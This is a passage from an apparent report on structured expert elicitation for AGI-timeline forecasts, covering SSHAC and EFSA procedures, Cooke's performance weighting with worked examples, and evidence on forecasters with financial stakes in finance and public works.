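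The procedure gives each participant a defined role. A resource expert presents data and their limitations without arguing for a conclusion. A proponent argues for a particular model and has to disclose its assumptions and defend it under questioning. Evaluators listen to the resource experts and proponents, decide which interpretations are technically defensible, and choose the weights. Proponents take no part in the weighting. Evaluators must give up advocacy, even if that means criticizing models they developed. The team's leader has to remove any evaluator who can't or won't stop favoring a side.

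A full-scale study has three workshops. The evaluators work out which issues matter most and what data exist at the first, and proponents of rival models debate at the second. The evaluators then build a preliminary model and defend it at the third before a peer review panel, which has followed the study since the planning stage. The panel then writes a letter on whether the study followed the procedure and justified its technical choices. Its members don't have to agree with the result. The organization paying for the study may send observers but can't intervene in the technical work. Cheaper versions can do without the workshops but keep the evaluators and the panel.

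The evaluators try to produce a distribution that covers the "center, body, and range" of defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimate, the shape around it and the outer limits. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove they have succeeded, so confidence in the result depends on the procedure and the panel's endorsement. Evaluators are also supposed to leave out any view they find indefensible rather than give it a small weight just to include everyone.

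One precaution is meant to keep evaluators from favoring the result the sponsor wants. A company may already have chosen a reactor design certified for a certain strength of earthquake shaking, and evaluators who know this may drift toward results below that limit. The NRC therefore suggests presenting early results only relative to a reference case, so that evaluators can see which assumptions matter without seeing whether the plant would pass. A study of AI timelines could do the same by telling its evaluators that slower chip production doubles the median wait for AGI, but not how long the wait is.

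### Admitting a lab executive only as a proponent

In a study of this kind, an executive serving only as a proponent could present his company's test results and argue that they point to AGI by 2029. The evaluators would question him and then hear someone argue for a much later date. His own probability would not enter the combined forecast, so he could influence it only by persuading the evaluators, whose job is to look for weaknesses in his case.

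This works only if the evaluators can check what he tells them. SSHAC evaluators share a database of everything relevant to the site, but the executive would choose which of his company's results to bring. The evaluators would need the right to ask for the rest, probably under a confidentiality agreement. They would also need an opposing proponent who knows nearly as much as he does, such as a former insider who has become skeptical. Finding the evaluators might be even harder. They need a strong technical background and no stake, but many people with that background have worked for AI companies, hope to, or have publicly dismissed the companies' claims. The NRC advises against letting one organization dominate the team.

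Leaving out the executive's probability also loses information if he is honest, because it sums up years of experience that he can't fit into a presentation. The organizer could elicit his distribution privately, keep it out of the combined forecast, and score his answers to shorter-term questions as they resolve. A good record over several years would be a reason to include him in a later study.

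The NRC allows an evaluator to act as a proponent for part of a study, as long as everyone knows about the switch. Some people in this position have revealed weaknesses in their own models or even proposed that nobody adopt them. But the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) cautions that it is psychologically difficult to switch roles completely. That guidance, which covers elicitation on any subject, also uses "proponent" in a different sense, for experts who make the judgments that other people then combine. The 2018 seismic guidelines would therefore exclude the estimate of an executive admitted as a proponent from the forecast, while the 2024 guidance would include it.

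### Rules on declaring interests and excluding experts

EFSA's 2014 guidance describes an invented case in which the organizers need to know how much bacteria will be in an imported food when it reaches the end user. They decide that people who handle the food will be more useful than people who study the bacteria, and look for six experts: an importer, a microbiologist, a food scientist, a border inspector and two quality inspectors from food processors. The importer attends as an adviser and doesn't necessarily give numbers, but this is because he may never have measured the bacteria, not because he profits from the trade.

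EFSA is much stricter about its own scientific panels and working groups. The rules in EFSA (2025) bar anyone who currently works for or invests in an affected industry from membership. People who have worked or consulted for a private organization on the subject must generally wait two years. A working group can ask for an exception if it can't find anyone else with essential expertise, but never for a current industry employee or investor. Such people can still attend as "hearing experts", who may present information and answer questions but may not draft, vote or join the discussion of the conclusions. This role is close to that of a SSHAC proponent, and is probably the only one the processors' inspectors could have in a working group today.

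EFSA introduced the two-year wait for industry and lobby employees only in 2018, after several allegations of conflicts of interest. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes recent courses that still teach EFSA's staff and experts the 2014 guidance, which predates that rule. EFSA can enforce its rules in ways that the organizer of an AI survey can't. It checks a random sample of declarations of interest twice a year, can demand tax records for those checks, and can ban an expert for up to ten years.

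Other bodies leave more to judgment. The European Commission tells applicants to its expert groups that declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify them. A British government *Declaration of Interests Form* asks committee members for five years of interests by default and says the information will be published. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC asks for a written statement of any conflict and advises against eliciting judgments from employees of companies that hold or seek a license "unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community".

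That exception could cover many AI insiders. The NRC's guidance would probably let someone who has worked with an unreleased model give a forecast, while EFSA's rules would exclude her from the judging regardless of her expertise. Exclusion makes sense when independent experts know nearly as much as the industry, as they may in food safety. In AI, it would remove almost everyone who has seen the newest systems. A researcher who left her company three years ago and sold her shares would meet EFSA's rules, but she would never have worked with the current models.

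### An invented session

Suppose a panel study of AI timelines includes Lena, who leads a research team at a frontier company. The organizer has borrowed steps from several protocols, and some have more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Record the stakes | Recommended by the NRC; EFSA requires declarations |
| Define the milestone | EFSA recommends an observable quantity; keeping insiders from setting the threshold is an addition |
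| Fix seed questions | Tested in dozens of applications of Cooke's method |
| Ask for the range before the best estimate | Tested as part of the four-step format |
| Ask for the strongest contrary case | Recommended in SSHAC studies, as technical challenge |
| Break the forecast into steps | Recommended by EFSA and the NRC |
| Discuss, then estimate again in private | Tested in the reef trial |

Before the interview, Lena writes down that she owns $3 million of her company's shares, that her team's budget depends on rapid progress, and that she predicted AGI by 2030 on a podcast last year. She adds that she saw internal test results this week. The organizer keeps this record so that analysts can later compare forecasts from people with large and small stakes, but he doesn't use it to adjust her forecast.

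The question is when an AI system, released or not, will first complete 90% of a fixed set of 200 month-long office projects to a standard that independent reviewers accept. Lena can say whether the wording is clear, but she can't help set the 90% threshold, because lowering it to 70% would make her forecast date earlier even if her beliefs stayed the same.

She then answers twelve seed questions in the same quantile format, including one about the best public score on a named benchmark next June and another about a chipmaker's revenue next quarter. None concerns her own company. Two specialists from outside the panel have checked that the questions are fair, as Hemming and colleagues advise.

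The interviewer asks the expert in private for her 5% quantile for the milestone's date (2028), then her 95% quantile (2038), and only then her median (2030). He checks the 95% quantile by asking whether she would bet at 19 to 1 that the milestone will come no later than 2038.

Next he asks her to imagine that it is 2045 and no system has passed. Lena says AI would have kept improving at work a computer can check but stalled on projects whose success is a matter of opinion, and eventually investors would have stopped paying for larger training runs. She says her team has already seen signs of such a stall. She moves her 95% quantile to 2050 and her median to the end of 2031.

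The interviewer then breaks her new median into steps. Lena gives an 80% chance that companies will have enough computing power by the end of 2031. If they do, she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will work reliably on month-long software projects by then, and if that happens, a 70% chance that it will also manage the other office projects. Multiplying these gives about 34%. If any of the steps fails, she gives a 10% chance of success by some other route, which adds almost 7 points and brings the total to about 40%, compared with the 50% she gave a minute earlier.

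Lena can revise either figure, and the organizer keeps both. An analyst with no shares in AI companies can check the 80% for computing power, so the panel needs to rely on her mainly for the 60%, where she knows more than anyone else in the study. But the choice of steps can introduce its own bias. A long list of conditions tends to make any event look unlikely, particularly if the interviewer forgets to ask about other routes.

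Finally, Lena reads and discusses the other panelists' forecasts and reasons, then privately submits a median of 2032. The organizer publishes only the panel's combined distribution, so her employer won't find out that she expects AGI later than its chief executive does.

Nothing in the session could have stopped Lena from saying 2029 regardless of what she believed. But where a podcast interview would only have required her to name the year, the session also required a range, a contrary case and conditional probabilities. She would have had to make all of these fit 2029, and other experts could have checked some of them.

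## Scoring calibration and weighting experts by performance

The organizer of Lena's panel still has to decide how much weight to give her forecast. Cooke's Classical Model weights experts only by their answers to the seed questions, so job titles and shareholdings make no difference. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) set out the formulas and compare the results with equal weighting in 45 expert panels, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanic eruptions.

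### From seed questions to weights

Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every seed question. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between there and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above that. The analyst works out the shares that actually fell in each interval, s₁ to s₄, and compares them with the expected shares, p₁ to p₄:

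D = 2N [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

N is the number of seed questions, and an empty interval adds nothing to D. D is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, D roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as D. This is a p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

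Suppose Maya and Tom each answer ten questions about AI one year ahead, such as the best public score on a benchmark, where a higher number means more progress. Maya's outcomes fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four intervals, from lowest to highest. Her D is 0.89 and her calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, because ten outcomes can't split into the ideal 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Tom expects too much progress, and his outcomes fall 4, 4, 2, 0. His D is 12.4 and his score is 0.006. An expert who expected too little progress, with outcomes falling 0, 2, 4, 4, would also score 0.006, so the analyst has to check the counts to see whether an expert expects too much progress or too little.

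The calibration score depends on where outcomes fall among an expert's quantiles, not on how close her medians are to the truth. *Cooke's Classical Model* (De Nooy, 2025) gives an example of two experts who answer ten questions almost identically. One expert's median is exactly right four times, but she scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. An exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the median, so her outcomes split 1, 6, 2, 1 across the four intervals.

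An expert could also be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range that an expert's four intervals cover, her information score on the question is

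I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

This version assumes a uniform background, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. Analysts use a logarithmic scale instead for quantities that vary by factors of ten or more. Suppose Maya's quantiles for the best benchmark score were 50, 65 and 80, Tom's were 70, 80 and 90, and the score turns out to be 68. The range runs from 46 to 94, and the information score is 0.21 for Maya and 0.55 for Tom.

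The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. An expert's weight is her calibration score times her average information score, divided by the sum of these products across the panel. Experts with calibration scores below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information scores on the seed questions.

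If Maya's and Tom's information scores on the benchmark question are typical, Maya gets 98% of the weight even without a cut-off. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 and Tom gives 70%. Equal weighting gives 45%, and performance weighting gives 21%. Tom's narrower ranges make him 2.6 times as informative as Maya, but her calibration score is 138 times his, so his advantage in information hardly affects the result. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report a similar pattern in real panels, where information scores usually vary by a factor of about three and calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude.

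In a study of invasive species, nine experts on the Great Lakes answered 13 seed questions about topics such as the commercial fish catch. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to less than one hundred-millionth. Seven experts got no weight, and the other two got 65% and 35%. Equal weighting would have given similar medians but 90% ranges that were 34% wider on average.

### How much depends on one or two outcomes

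With only ten questions, the panel's forecast is very sensitive to Tom's luck. The table shows what would have happened if one or two of the outcomes below his 5% quantiles had been slightly higher, with no cut-off and Maya's results unchanged.

| Tom's outcomes, lowest interval first | Tom's calibration score | Tom's weight | Combined chance of AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | 0.006 | 2% | 21% |
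| 3, 5, 2, 0 | 0.036 | 10% | 25% |
| 2, 6, 2, 0 | 0.12 | 28% | 34% |

A cut-off makes the change more abrupt. With a cut-off of 0.05, Tom's weight would jump from zero to 28% between the second row and the third.

The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. A single strong model released in May could raise several benchmark scores above Tom's 5% quantiles at once, but the formula treats each question as separate evidence. Analysts can correct for this by using a smaller N and leaving the shares unchanged. In a Dutch study of flood defenses, Cooke and Goossens counted 47 seed outcomes as ten, partly because many came from the same measuring stations. If Tom's ten questions counted as only five independent ones, his score would be 0.10 instead of 0.006.

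Real panels show the same instability. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined a study of melting ice sheets in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. They recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0% to 100%. De Nooy removed experts and questions from 49 studies and found that combined forecasts were more stable in larger panels. Extra seed questions helped with some weighting methods but showed no clear benefit with others.

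### Tests against equal weighting

In 27 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens analyzed, the performance-weighted forecast had a better combined score than both the equal-weighted forecast and the best single expert. Equal weighting had the best score in only one panel. But these scores come from the same seed questions that set the weights, which gives performance weighting an advantage.

The fairest test would use the questions the panel was set up to answer. This is rarely possible, because organizers consult experts when they can't get the answers any other way. Colson and Cooke count 45 studies, and researchers later observed those answers in only two of them. In one, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts forecast office rents for a Dutch property investor. The seed questions were about rent indices for large cities, and a year later the researchers checked the forecasts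 for the firm's own buildings. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one portfolio manager. Over both sets of questions, his forecast had a calibration score of 0.82, against 0.005 for equal weighting, though the equal-weighted medians were slightly closer to the actual rents. The risk analysts presumably had less reason to be optimistic about rents, but they had the two lowest calibration scores on the seed questions. A panel of five proves little, but neutral experts aren't necessarily well calibrated.

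Researchers have otherwise relied on cross-validation, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to test the method this way. He left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weighting won in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win in nine or more studies about a fifth of the time by chance.

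In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) rechecked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but argued that the test is biased. Removing a question increases the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the combined forecast is then used to predict that same question. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. Cooke instead split the seed questions in half in 13 studies and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times.

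Later tests were larger. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews work by Eggstaff and colleagues (2014), who took 62 studies and tried every way of dividing the seed questions between setting the weights and testing them. Performance weighting did significantly better than equal weighting, and its median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions overlap heavily, since a study with ten seed questions yields 1,022 splits, so the number of studies is a better measure of the amount of evidence. Colson and Cooke then tested 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, and performance weighting did better in 26 of them.

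Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of them because its forecasts were more informative, although its average calibration score was lower (0.43 versus 0.54). It helped most in panels where the best expert was very well calibrated. When that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weighting typically had a combined score 2.1 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.2 times in the other panels.

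The 2019 draft also tests whether experts differ in skill. For each study, the researchers randomly reassigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by luck, their average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Skill therefore persists from one question to the next within a panel. It is also rare, since only 133 of the 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05.

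Hanea and colleagues tested Cooke's weights on yes-or-no questions about world events, with people who had done well in the previous year of a forecasting tournament. The weights improved the group's Brier score slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Discussion seemed to help more. Most participants who revised their answers after discussion moved closer to the actual outcome, and those who posted more comments and sources had better scores. No control group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. Hanea and colleagues also caution that the benefits may not extend to groups whose members seek status or guard information, as AI insiders may well do.

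### The case for equal weighting

For decades, economists have found that a simple average of forecasts often does as well as, or better than, an average weighted by past performance. Estimated weights contain errors, and when they are based on few past forecasts, as they would be with ten seed questions about AI, the errors can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it.

Equal weighting also takes less work. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most of their studies took one to three person-months, part of which went into developing seed questions. Equal weighting was also better calibrated on average when researchers tested both methods on new questions. A government planning around AGI might reasonably prefer the better-calibrated forecast, because a range that is too narrow could be more harmful than one that is too wide. Performance weighting scores higher overall in these comparisons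 partly because the researchers judge each method by the product of calibration and information, which they also use to set the weights.

Much of the improvement in the medians comes from combining whole distributions instead of averaging the experts' best guesses. In the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times that of an equal-weight combination of the full distributions. An organizer who already combines full distributions would therefore reduce the typical error by only about another 12% by adding performance weights. The comparison seems to use the same questions that set the weights, in which case the real gain would be smaller.

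The research has its own conflict of interest, because Cooke invented the method and is an author of most of the favorable studies. Clemen, an outsider, got a weaker result. So did Lin and Cheng, who found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the test to 40. Cooke (2016) replies in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* that many of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match the published results, and he lists the discrepancies study by study. He has also made the data public so others can check his claims, and a separate team, Eggstaff and colleagues, got a favorable result. The evidence probably favors performance weighting for panels like those in the database, where experts answer questions close to their daily work. But the advantage is modest and might not appear in an AI panel with ten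 related seed questions.

Some organizers use equal weights to keep any one interest group from dominating. They invite the same number of experts from each group with a stake in the result, an approach Cooke and Goossens call "political consensus". An AI panel could do this with company staff, academics and investors. The result would depend on how the organizer defined the groups, and it would be accurate only if the groups' biases happened to cancel out.

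### When an expert has a stake

If Tom's optimism is sincere, the Classical Model handles it well. He loses nearly all his weight, and nobody has to ask about his shares or guess at his motives. But the weights don't correct his forecast, so the panel also loses whatever he knows. (An analyst with a model of his bias could try to adjust his forecast instead.)

The weights are also only relative. If everyone on a panel were like Tom, the least optimistic of them might get most of the weight, and the combined forecast would still be too early. In about a fifth of the 33 newer studies, no expert's calibration score was above 0.05. The organizer should therefore check the combined forecast's calibration score and, if it is very low, warn readers or look for other experts.

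Suppose Nadia, a founder, privately puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 20% but reports 70% because she wants investors to hear that number. She answers the seed questions honestly and as well as Maya does. In a panel of nine with equal weights, her exaggeration would raise the combined forecast by about 6 percentage points. If she had the 65% weight that the top expert had in the Great Lakes study, it would raise the forecast by 32 points. If she had all the weight, as a single expert did in 15 of the 45 older panels, it would raise the forecast by the full 50 points.

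Cooke and Goossens use the cut-off partly to stop experts from "tilting their assessments to achieve a desired outcome". Cooke proves that, over many questions, an expert who wants the most weight does best by stating her real probabilities. But this result applies only to the seed questions. In the earlier algebra, a high score on them increases Nadia's gain from influence, b, while the penalty on the AGI question, k, remains zero.

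In a common version of the method, called "item weights", an expert's weight on each question depends on how narrow her range is for that question. This lets her signal when she knows less than usual, but it also lets an expert with a stake gain weight by giving too narrow a range. Colson and Cooke (2018) report that analysts use item weights more often than "global" weights, which depend only on the seed questions. Suppose Nadia and Maya have the same calibration score, but Nadia's range for AGI is narrow enough to triple her information score on that question. Her weight there rises from 50% to 75%, and nobody can show for years that her range was too narrow. Global weights would be safer for any panel that includes people with a stake.

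Nadia can do even better if she knows the answers to the seed questions and the scoring formula. She could give ranges one point wide and place them so that the true answers fell 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four intervals. The spread matters because if her medians exactly matched the truth on all ten questions, every outcome would fall in the second interval, and her calibration score would be about 0.001. With the narrow ranges, her information score on the benchmark question would be about 3.2, about fifteen times Maya's. If that were typical of all ten questions, she would get about 94% of the weight in a panel with Maya and Tom. An analyst would probably notice ranges that narrow, but Nadia could instead make hers half as wide as everyone else's.

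The organizer can limit the damage by capping weights. With a cap of 20%, Nadia's exaggeration could raise the forecast by at most 10 points. Analysts who use the Classical Model also routinely leave out each expert in turn and recalculate. If the chance of AGI by 2032 fell from 60% to 25% without Nadia, readers would know that the result depended on one founder, although they still couldn't tell whether she was lying or better informed.

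### Which AI questions could serve as seeds

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field, closely resembles the question of interest, and has an answer the experts don't know. General-knowledge questions don't qualify. Colson and Cooke (2018) note that experts do no better on them than other people, and that scores on them don't predict performance in the experts' field. In the Dutch flood study, the seed questions concerned water levels about 2 meters above normal, and the questions of interest concerned levels above 3.5 meters.

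Lena's milestone, success on month-long office projects, allows something similar. Seed questions could ask how many day-long and week-long projects the best public model will complete next year, with reviewers judging the results in the same way. The organizer could also run today's public models on new projects and keep the results secret until the panel has answered. Those results would be available immediately, and no company could know them in advance, though insiders would still benefit from knowing the models well. Unpublished trials of how much AI speeds up experienced engineers would have the same advantages.

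Forecasts of a company's chip spending or its next model's benchmark score are riskier to score, because some insiders already know the answer. Leaving out questions about an expert's own employer helps, but executives may also know their suppliers' and partners' plans. Someone who knows what next year's models can do does have an advantage in forecasting the year after. But a good score on these questions reflects access to information and is weak evidence of how well the expert would judge a date in the 2040s. The organizer could score questions that depend on confidential information separately and leave them out of the weights.

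Questions can also be too far from what the experts know. In a study of space debris, the seed questions asked how much debris had entered orbit in particular years. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the yearly amounts were quite random. Asking an engineer who tests AI models to forecast cloud revenue could fail in the same way.

Even good seed questions may favor the wrong skill. In a study at the Amsterdam stock exchange, experts forecast each day's opening price the evening before. They were very well calibrated, but they predicted the price no better than a historical average. Someone forecasting AI progress could likewise earn a high score by extending last year's trends with sensible margins of error. This works over one year because the chips and most of the methods already exist, but a forecast for 2045 depends on whether the trends last.

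None of the cross-validation studies addresses this problem, because they test experts on more seed questions of the same kind. Two experts could make identical forecasts for every benchmark next June, and so earn the same seed scores, but disagree about whether current methods will stall in the 2030s. Questions that resolve in three and five years would bear more directly on that disagreement, such as whether AI will manage week-long projects as reliably as day-long ones. A panel that began in 2026 could not use the five-year answers until 2031, by which time some insiders expect AGI to have arrived.

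## Studies of forecasters with financial stakes in other fields

Nobody can check for years whether a founder like Nadia skewed her AGI forecast. Researchers in finance, economics and transport planning have studied forecasters with similar financial stakes whose predictions could be checked much sooner, often comparing them with forecasters who had less to gain.

### Analysts whose bank sold the shares

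When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter sets the price and finds the buyers. The bank also employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack report in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that in the 1990s, analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. They quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

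The underwriter also knows the company unusually well because its staff investigate the business before the sale. Its analysts might therefore give better advice than their rivals. Michaely and Womack tested this on 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 buy recommendations from the companies' first year on the market, 112 by the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 by analysts at other banks.

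In the year after a recommendation, shares recommended by underwriters' analysts trailed companies of similar size by 5.3% on average, while shares recommended by other analysts beat such companies by 13.1%. Adjusting for company size, industry and timing reduced the gap from 18.4 percentage points to 15.5. Of the 14 major banks, 12 did worse when they recommended their own clients than when they recommended other banks' clients, so differences in skill between banks can't explain the gap.

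Some of the gap may have arisen because underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, perhaps to prop them up, while other analysts recommended shares that had been rising. Rising shares often keep rising for several months, and the adjustment didn't allow for that. Even so, the underwriters' privileged access didn't make their advice better. In a separate analysis of returns over two years, a recommendation from another bank was associated with a return about 30 percentage points higher, while one from the underwriter made no significant difference.

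Stock prices rose by 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4% around anyone else's, although the difference could be due to chance. Within three months the gap had grown to 8.9 percentage points, so if investors were discounting the underwriters' advice, they didn't discount it enough.

The returns in Michaely and Womack's study fit three explanations. Analysts may have knowingly helped their banks, they may have become sincerely attached to companies whose share sales they worked on, or companies may have chosen the banks that valued them most highly. Michaely and Womack preferred the first explanation. They asked 26 finance professionals to choose between the first and the third, and 23 chose deliberate bias, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are interesting because they reflect badly on their own industry, but a poll can only show what insiders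 suspect about each other.

### Analysts who give two answers

Analysts often publish both a forecast of a company's earnings per share and a recommendation. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) compares the two to separate deliberate distortion from real optimism. Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share. Two others rate it a strong buy, but one forecasts $2.20 and the other $1.95. The first probably believes her own recommendation. The second is praising the shares to investors while giving a forecast that won't embarrass him when the company reports its results.

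Malmendier and Shanthikumar find that analysts commonly recommend a stock while forecasting modest earnings for the company, and do so more often when their incentives conflict with investors' interests. This doesn't prove that any particular analyst is lying, since an honest analyst may think that a company with modest earnings is still underpriced.

An earnings forecast is easier to check than a recommendation because the company will publish an exact figure, usually within a year, while a "buy" rating has no fixed date or agreed test of success. The audience also matters. In earlier work, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large investors discounted analysts' recommendations while small investors tended to follow them literally. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) point out in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* that other researchers have found that analysts give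 overly optimistic recommendations to attract trades from the public but pass useful information to fund managers they know.

Someone assessing an AI executive's forecast could look for the same mismatch. Suppose he tells an interviewer that AGI will arrive by 2029, but his company's confidential budget assumes the company will need thousands more office staff in 2032. The budget is probably closer to what he believes, because his colleagues will have to work within it.

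### Forecasts that are hard to check

Company managers also forecast their companies' earnings. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, studied 955 annual forecasts by 600 companies between 1996 and 2000. They used each company's first forecast of the year, made on average 191 days before the financial year ended. They also measured how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts, because a manager who exaggerates unpredictable earnings can blame the miss on bad luck.

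As earnings became harder to predict, financially distressed companies became more optimistic relative to healthy ones, perhaps because their managers were trying to keep their jobs. Companies in industries with a few dominant firms became more pessimistic relative to other companies, perhaps to make their industries look less attractive to new competitors. The first effect was nine standard errors from zero and the second a little over three. In the version published in 2005, Rogers and Stocken also examine incentives from lawsuits and insider trading, and again find that misreporting depends on how easily investors can detect it.

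The average forecast exceeded actual earnings by 1.5% to 1.8% of the share price. For a company that had a $40 share price and went on to earn $2.00 per share, this means a forecast of about $2.60 to $2.70. A few very large misses may account for much of that average. The results don't show that the distressed managers were lying, because uncertainty also leaves more room for sincere hope.

When a manager forecast higher earnings than analysts expected, share prices moved as if investors had allowed for the likely exaggeration. But investors at first took forecasts of lower earnings at face value, although these were just as inflated, and prices adjusted only over the next six weeks or so. A manager who admits to bad news may still be understating it. Likewise, an AI executive who moves his public date from 2027 to 2029 may privately expect 2032, which listeners would miss if they took the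 delay as a sign of candor.

Rogers and Stocken found that a company's previous forecast error didn't significantly predict its next one, even when they left out companies with no earlier forecast. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use insiders' past errors to correct their forecasts.

They did not test whether managers exaggerate when they want to raise money, because earlier research had found that forecasts were unbiased in that situation, where the threat of lawsuits is severe. AI companies also raise a great deal of money, but an executive who tells a podcast that AGI is three years away has little reason to expect a lawsuit if it takes ten. US law protects forecasts that managers make in good faith, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the executive hadn't believed the forecast.

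Promoters of large transport projects wait much longer to see whether their forecasts were right. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the final costs of 258 projects with the forecasts governments had when they decided to build. Costs overran by 28% on average, from 20% for roads to 45% for rail, and the forecasts had not improved in seventy years. In a 2005 study, they found that 27 rail projects attracted about half the forecast number of passengers on average, while traffic on 183 road projects was about 10% higher than forecast.

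Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue that honest mistakes would not be so one-sided for so long, and conclude that promoters misrepresent costs to get projects approved. Selection could produce overruns even if every promoter were honest. Suppose ten equally useful projects would each cost $1 billion, the estimates have a standard deviation of $200 million, and the government funds whichever looks cheapest. The winning estimate will average about $690 million, so the typical winner will overrun by about 45%.

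Something similar probably happens to timeline forecasts. If investors back founders who forecast the earliest dates, and journalists then quote those founders, the dates that reach the public will be too early on average even if insiders as a whole are unbiased. A survey of all staff at several companies would avoid much of this problem, because nobody would choose respondents by their answers.

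### Forecasters who want attention

Many economic forecasters gain from publicity whether the economy grows or shrinks. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth that 129 firms submitted to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. The newsletter holds an annual dinner for the most accurate forecaster, and the press tends to celebrate the winners of such contests and ignore the losers.

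Independent forecasters, who benefit most from favorable publicity, tended to stray furthest from the average forecast. Economists at banks and industrial companies, whose employers have more use for accuracy, stayed closest to it. Laster and colleagues relate the difference to who uses the forecasts, since intensive users monitor performance closely, while occasional users are drawn to whoever did best last time.

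Straying from the average forecast usually reduced accuracy. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the average over the whole period, and the typical error of the average was 22% smaller than that of individual firms. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did so in both. Some firms may have strayed because they trusted their own models too much, which would look the same in the data as straying to get attention.

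The desire for publicity seems to have spread the forecasts out without pulling them in one direction. In five of the six employer groups, the average forecast was within a tenth of a percentage point of the consensus. But a stake in the outcome itself can pull forecasts in one direction. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned toward outcomes that would benefit their employers.

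This difference matters when an analyst combines forecasts. If AI commentators only wanted attention, some would predict AGI in 2027 and others would predict never, and the median might be about right. If they all held shares that gain value when people expect AGI soon, their forecasts would err toward early dates, and so would the median.

### Disclosing the stake

One obvious remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 students. Some estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators.

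Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the payment was kept secret from the estimators, and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the payment discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they made higher estimates and earned less money than those who didn't know.

Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have disclosed a conflict, or they may exaggerate to offset how much they expect their advice to be discounted. The experiment leaves out much of what restrains real advisers, because the students dealt with strangers and could not avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and found that they tended to decline it if they would have to disclose it. Church and Kuang (2009) found experimentally that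 disclosure reduced bias when investors could also punish the adviser.

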